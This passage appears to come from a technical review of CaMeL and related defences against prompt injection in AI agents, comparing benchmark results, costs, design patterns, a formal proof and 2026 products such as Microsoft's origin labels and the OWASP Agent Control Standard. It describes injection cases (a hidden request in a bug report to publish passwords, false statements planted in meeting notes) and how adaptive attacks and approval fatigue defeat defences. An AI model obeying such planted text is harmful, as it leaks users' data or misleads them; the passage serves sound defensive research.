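Later tests found that CaMeL stopped the assistant from completing many more tasks than earlier results had suggested. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own run without a defence. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark through an adapter.

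| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison run | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, o3 | 84%, no defence | 77% | None within its scope |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | 83%, no defence | 54% | None |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 69%, CaMeL without policies | 37.5% | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| *SecureClaw* | 61%, the rival design | 30% | 0 of 629 |

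These figures come from different models, policies and software, so they don't form a trend, but they show that an operator can't assume a loss of only seven percentage points. The planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data, which favours models that are good at programming. On another benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered performance by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

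The banking results also show the effect of each of CaMeL's two parts. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs, so keeping the planning model away from untrusted text stopped nearly all of them. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks from 66 to 36 out of 96.

The choice of attacks makes the version without policies look safer than it is, so the policies seem less worthwhile than they are. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attacker needed a tool call that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment during a request to summarise transactions. The policies matter in the remaining third, where the program already contains the kind of call the attacker wants. A real attacker who can guess what users will ask for would concentrate on those cases.

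The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output. This method offers no guarantee, but it also stopped every attack, and the assistant completed 74% of the tasks. They conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, but they caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. AgentDojo results no longer separate good defences from mediocre ones, so the case for CaMeL has to rest on its guarantees.

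Attackers who adapted to their target broke most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Narisetty and colleagues report that designs like CaMeL have not had a comparable independent test. They ran a small test of Progent, a related system that applies fixed rules to tool calls. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a weak open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, at 2.6%. This is consistent with fixed rules being harder to get around than detectors, but one handmade attack is too little evidence to settle the question.

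CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured averages of 165 and 105 seconds per task with two models, and describes this as one to two orders of magnitude slower than no defence. Its other figures imply that CaMeL took roughly ten times as long, the lower end of that range. The paper's own defence took 32 to 41 seconds, about three times as long as no defence, so a task without any defence took about 11 to 14 seconds.

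### Where fixed rules become a burden

Someone has to write a policy for each tool and revise it when the tool or the organisation changes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that a company with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules. Tallam and Miller work for a small security vendor, but the concern is reasonable. Even the policy for Bob's email depends on an up-to-date address book and correct sharing settings on every file.

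When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the assistant asks the user to approve it, and people who see many such requests stop reading them. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 results from an attack. The user will see a dangerous request about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged.

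What the user is asked to approve also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares approving a tool with approving an exact call. If a user approves "send an email", the assistant can use that approval to send a message the user never saw. If they approve a particular text and recipient, the assistant can send only that text to that recipient.

The design doesn't suit tasks that can't be planned before reading the untrusted text, such as "Do what the client asks in this email." A strict policy blocks such requests, and loosening it lets whoever wrote the email direct the assistant. Even for ordinary tasks, the planning model needs a description of the form each tool's output will take. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description before the assistants worked reasonably well.

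Operating a computer by clicking on the screen is particularly awkward for CaMeL, because the plan has to allow for every window that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to this kind of work. On 17 tasks, the assistant produced about 456,000 output tokens, compared with 13,000 without a defence, mostly because the plans were long. The total cost was still only $5.40, or about 32 cents a task.

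CaMeL also doesn't check the content of the assistant's replies. Suppose the contractor adds a false statement to the meeting notes, such as "Bob has agreed to the higher price", and the user asks for a summary. The reading model repeats the statement and the program displays it. No policy blocks this, because showing users a summary of their own notes is allowed. A grounding check would pass it too, since the statement is in the notes. An insulting summary would also get through unless a moderation filter caught it. Tallam and Miller therefore recommend a separate check on the assistant's final reply to the user.

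### Simpler ways to limit a misled model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six arrangements, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
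|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get one file wrongly counted, for example as an invoice |
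| Dual LLM | A planning model handles the reading model's findings only as placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a full program | Change values, within the policies |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

Several of these design patterns are much simpler to implement than CaMeL and suit a narrow service. For example, a shop's assistant that only links to a customer's last order or the password page can use an action selector, which needs no tags or interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they advise operators to give up some flexibility.

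The simplest rule, which David C recommends, is that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. An assistant that has read notes edited by the contractor could then do only what the contractor could, so it couldn't send Bob the budget, a task CaMeL can complete. But an assistant that only summarises incoming email can still do its whole job under the simpler rule, and its operator has far fewer policies to maintain.

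Dongol proved a version of this rule with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL in November 2026. The proof compares an assistant with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The assistant counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal. For example, if the user wants anyone who requests a meeting to receive their calendar, an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing extra, but it would reveal something extra if it obeyed an instruction to send a password-reset code.

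Under the theorem, an assistant is secure in this sense if the software withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use by the time the assistant first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call, that private data doesn't affect when the model obeys the instruction, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. It covers leaks, not other unwanted actions. Dongol notes that software that blocked every call would count as secure, so operators have to measure separately how much useful work the assistant can still do.

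### Follow-up designs and products in 2026

Organisations increasingly have one assistant pass work to others, and CaMeL's guarantees don't automatically hold when they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that untrusted text can come to be treated as trusted again when one CaMeL assistant passes it to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the data arrives as placeholders that keep its tags.

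They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several assistants. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL assistants and none with multi-CaMeL. On their other benchmark, the new protocol lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. They ran all these tests without policies, so the results give little evidence of how much a full installation would reduce task completion.

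Microsoft has put related ideas into products, but only as experimental features. On 20 May 2026 it announced origin labels for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building assistants. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts public bug reports, one of which contains a hidden request to publish a file of passwords. The request may fool the assistant into opening the file, but opening it marks everything that follows as private, and the tool for posting public comments doesn't accept private material.

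This is less precise than CaMeL, because the labels apply to the whole session. After one untrusted bug report, the assistant can't use its file-writing tool again unless the developer removes the report from the session or a person approves the call. The software also treats any data source without a label as trusted and public. The opposite default would be safer, because a forgotten label would cause an unnecessary approval request instead of a leak. Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept this change.

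The same labels can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer unread email. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. Only people who could read both messages may receive a reply based on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply at once. Microsoft and GitHub have built an experimental version into GitHub's command-line coding assistant, but it doesn't yet cover every tool.

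Each of these products enforces its rules in its own way. On 2 September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard's first public version dates from 27 May, according to *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents* (Fogel, 2026), which comes from a security company that helped write the standard. Microsoft publishes a separate document with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification.

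Under OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, organisations should be able to see what an assistant is, what it can access, what it did and why, and to control it while it runs. Platforms therefore have to provide hooks, defined points where outside software can intervene. Operators write their policies in a form that works across platforms, and the software enforces them at these hooks.

A hook can enforce a policy only if it has the information the policy depends on. For example, an operator could use a hook to require approval for any address that came from an untrusted file. But if the assistant mixes the user's request and the file's text in a single prompt, it has no reliable record of where the address came from, so the operator would have to require approval for every address.
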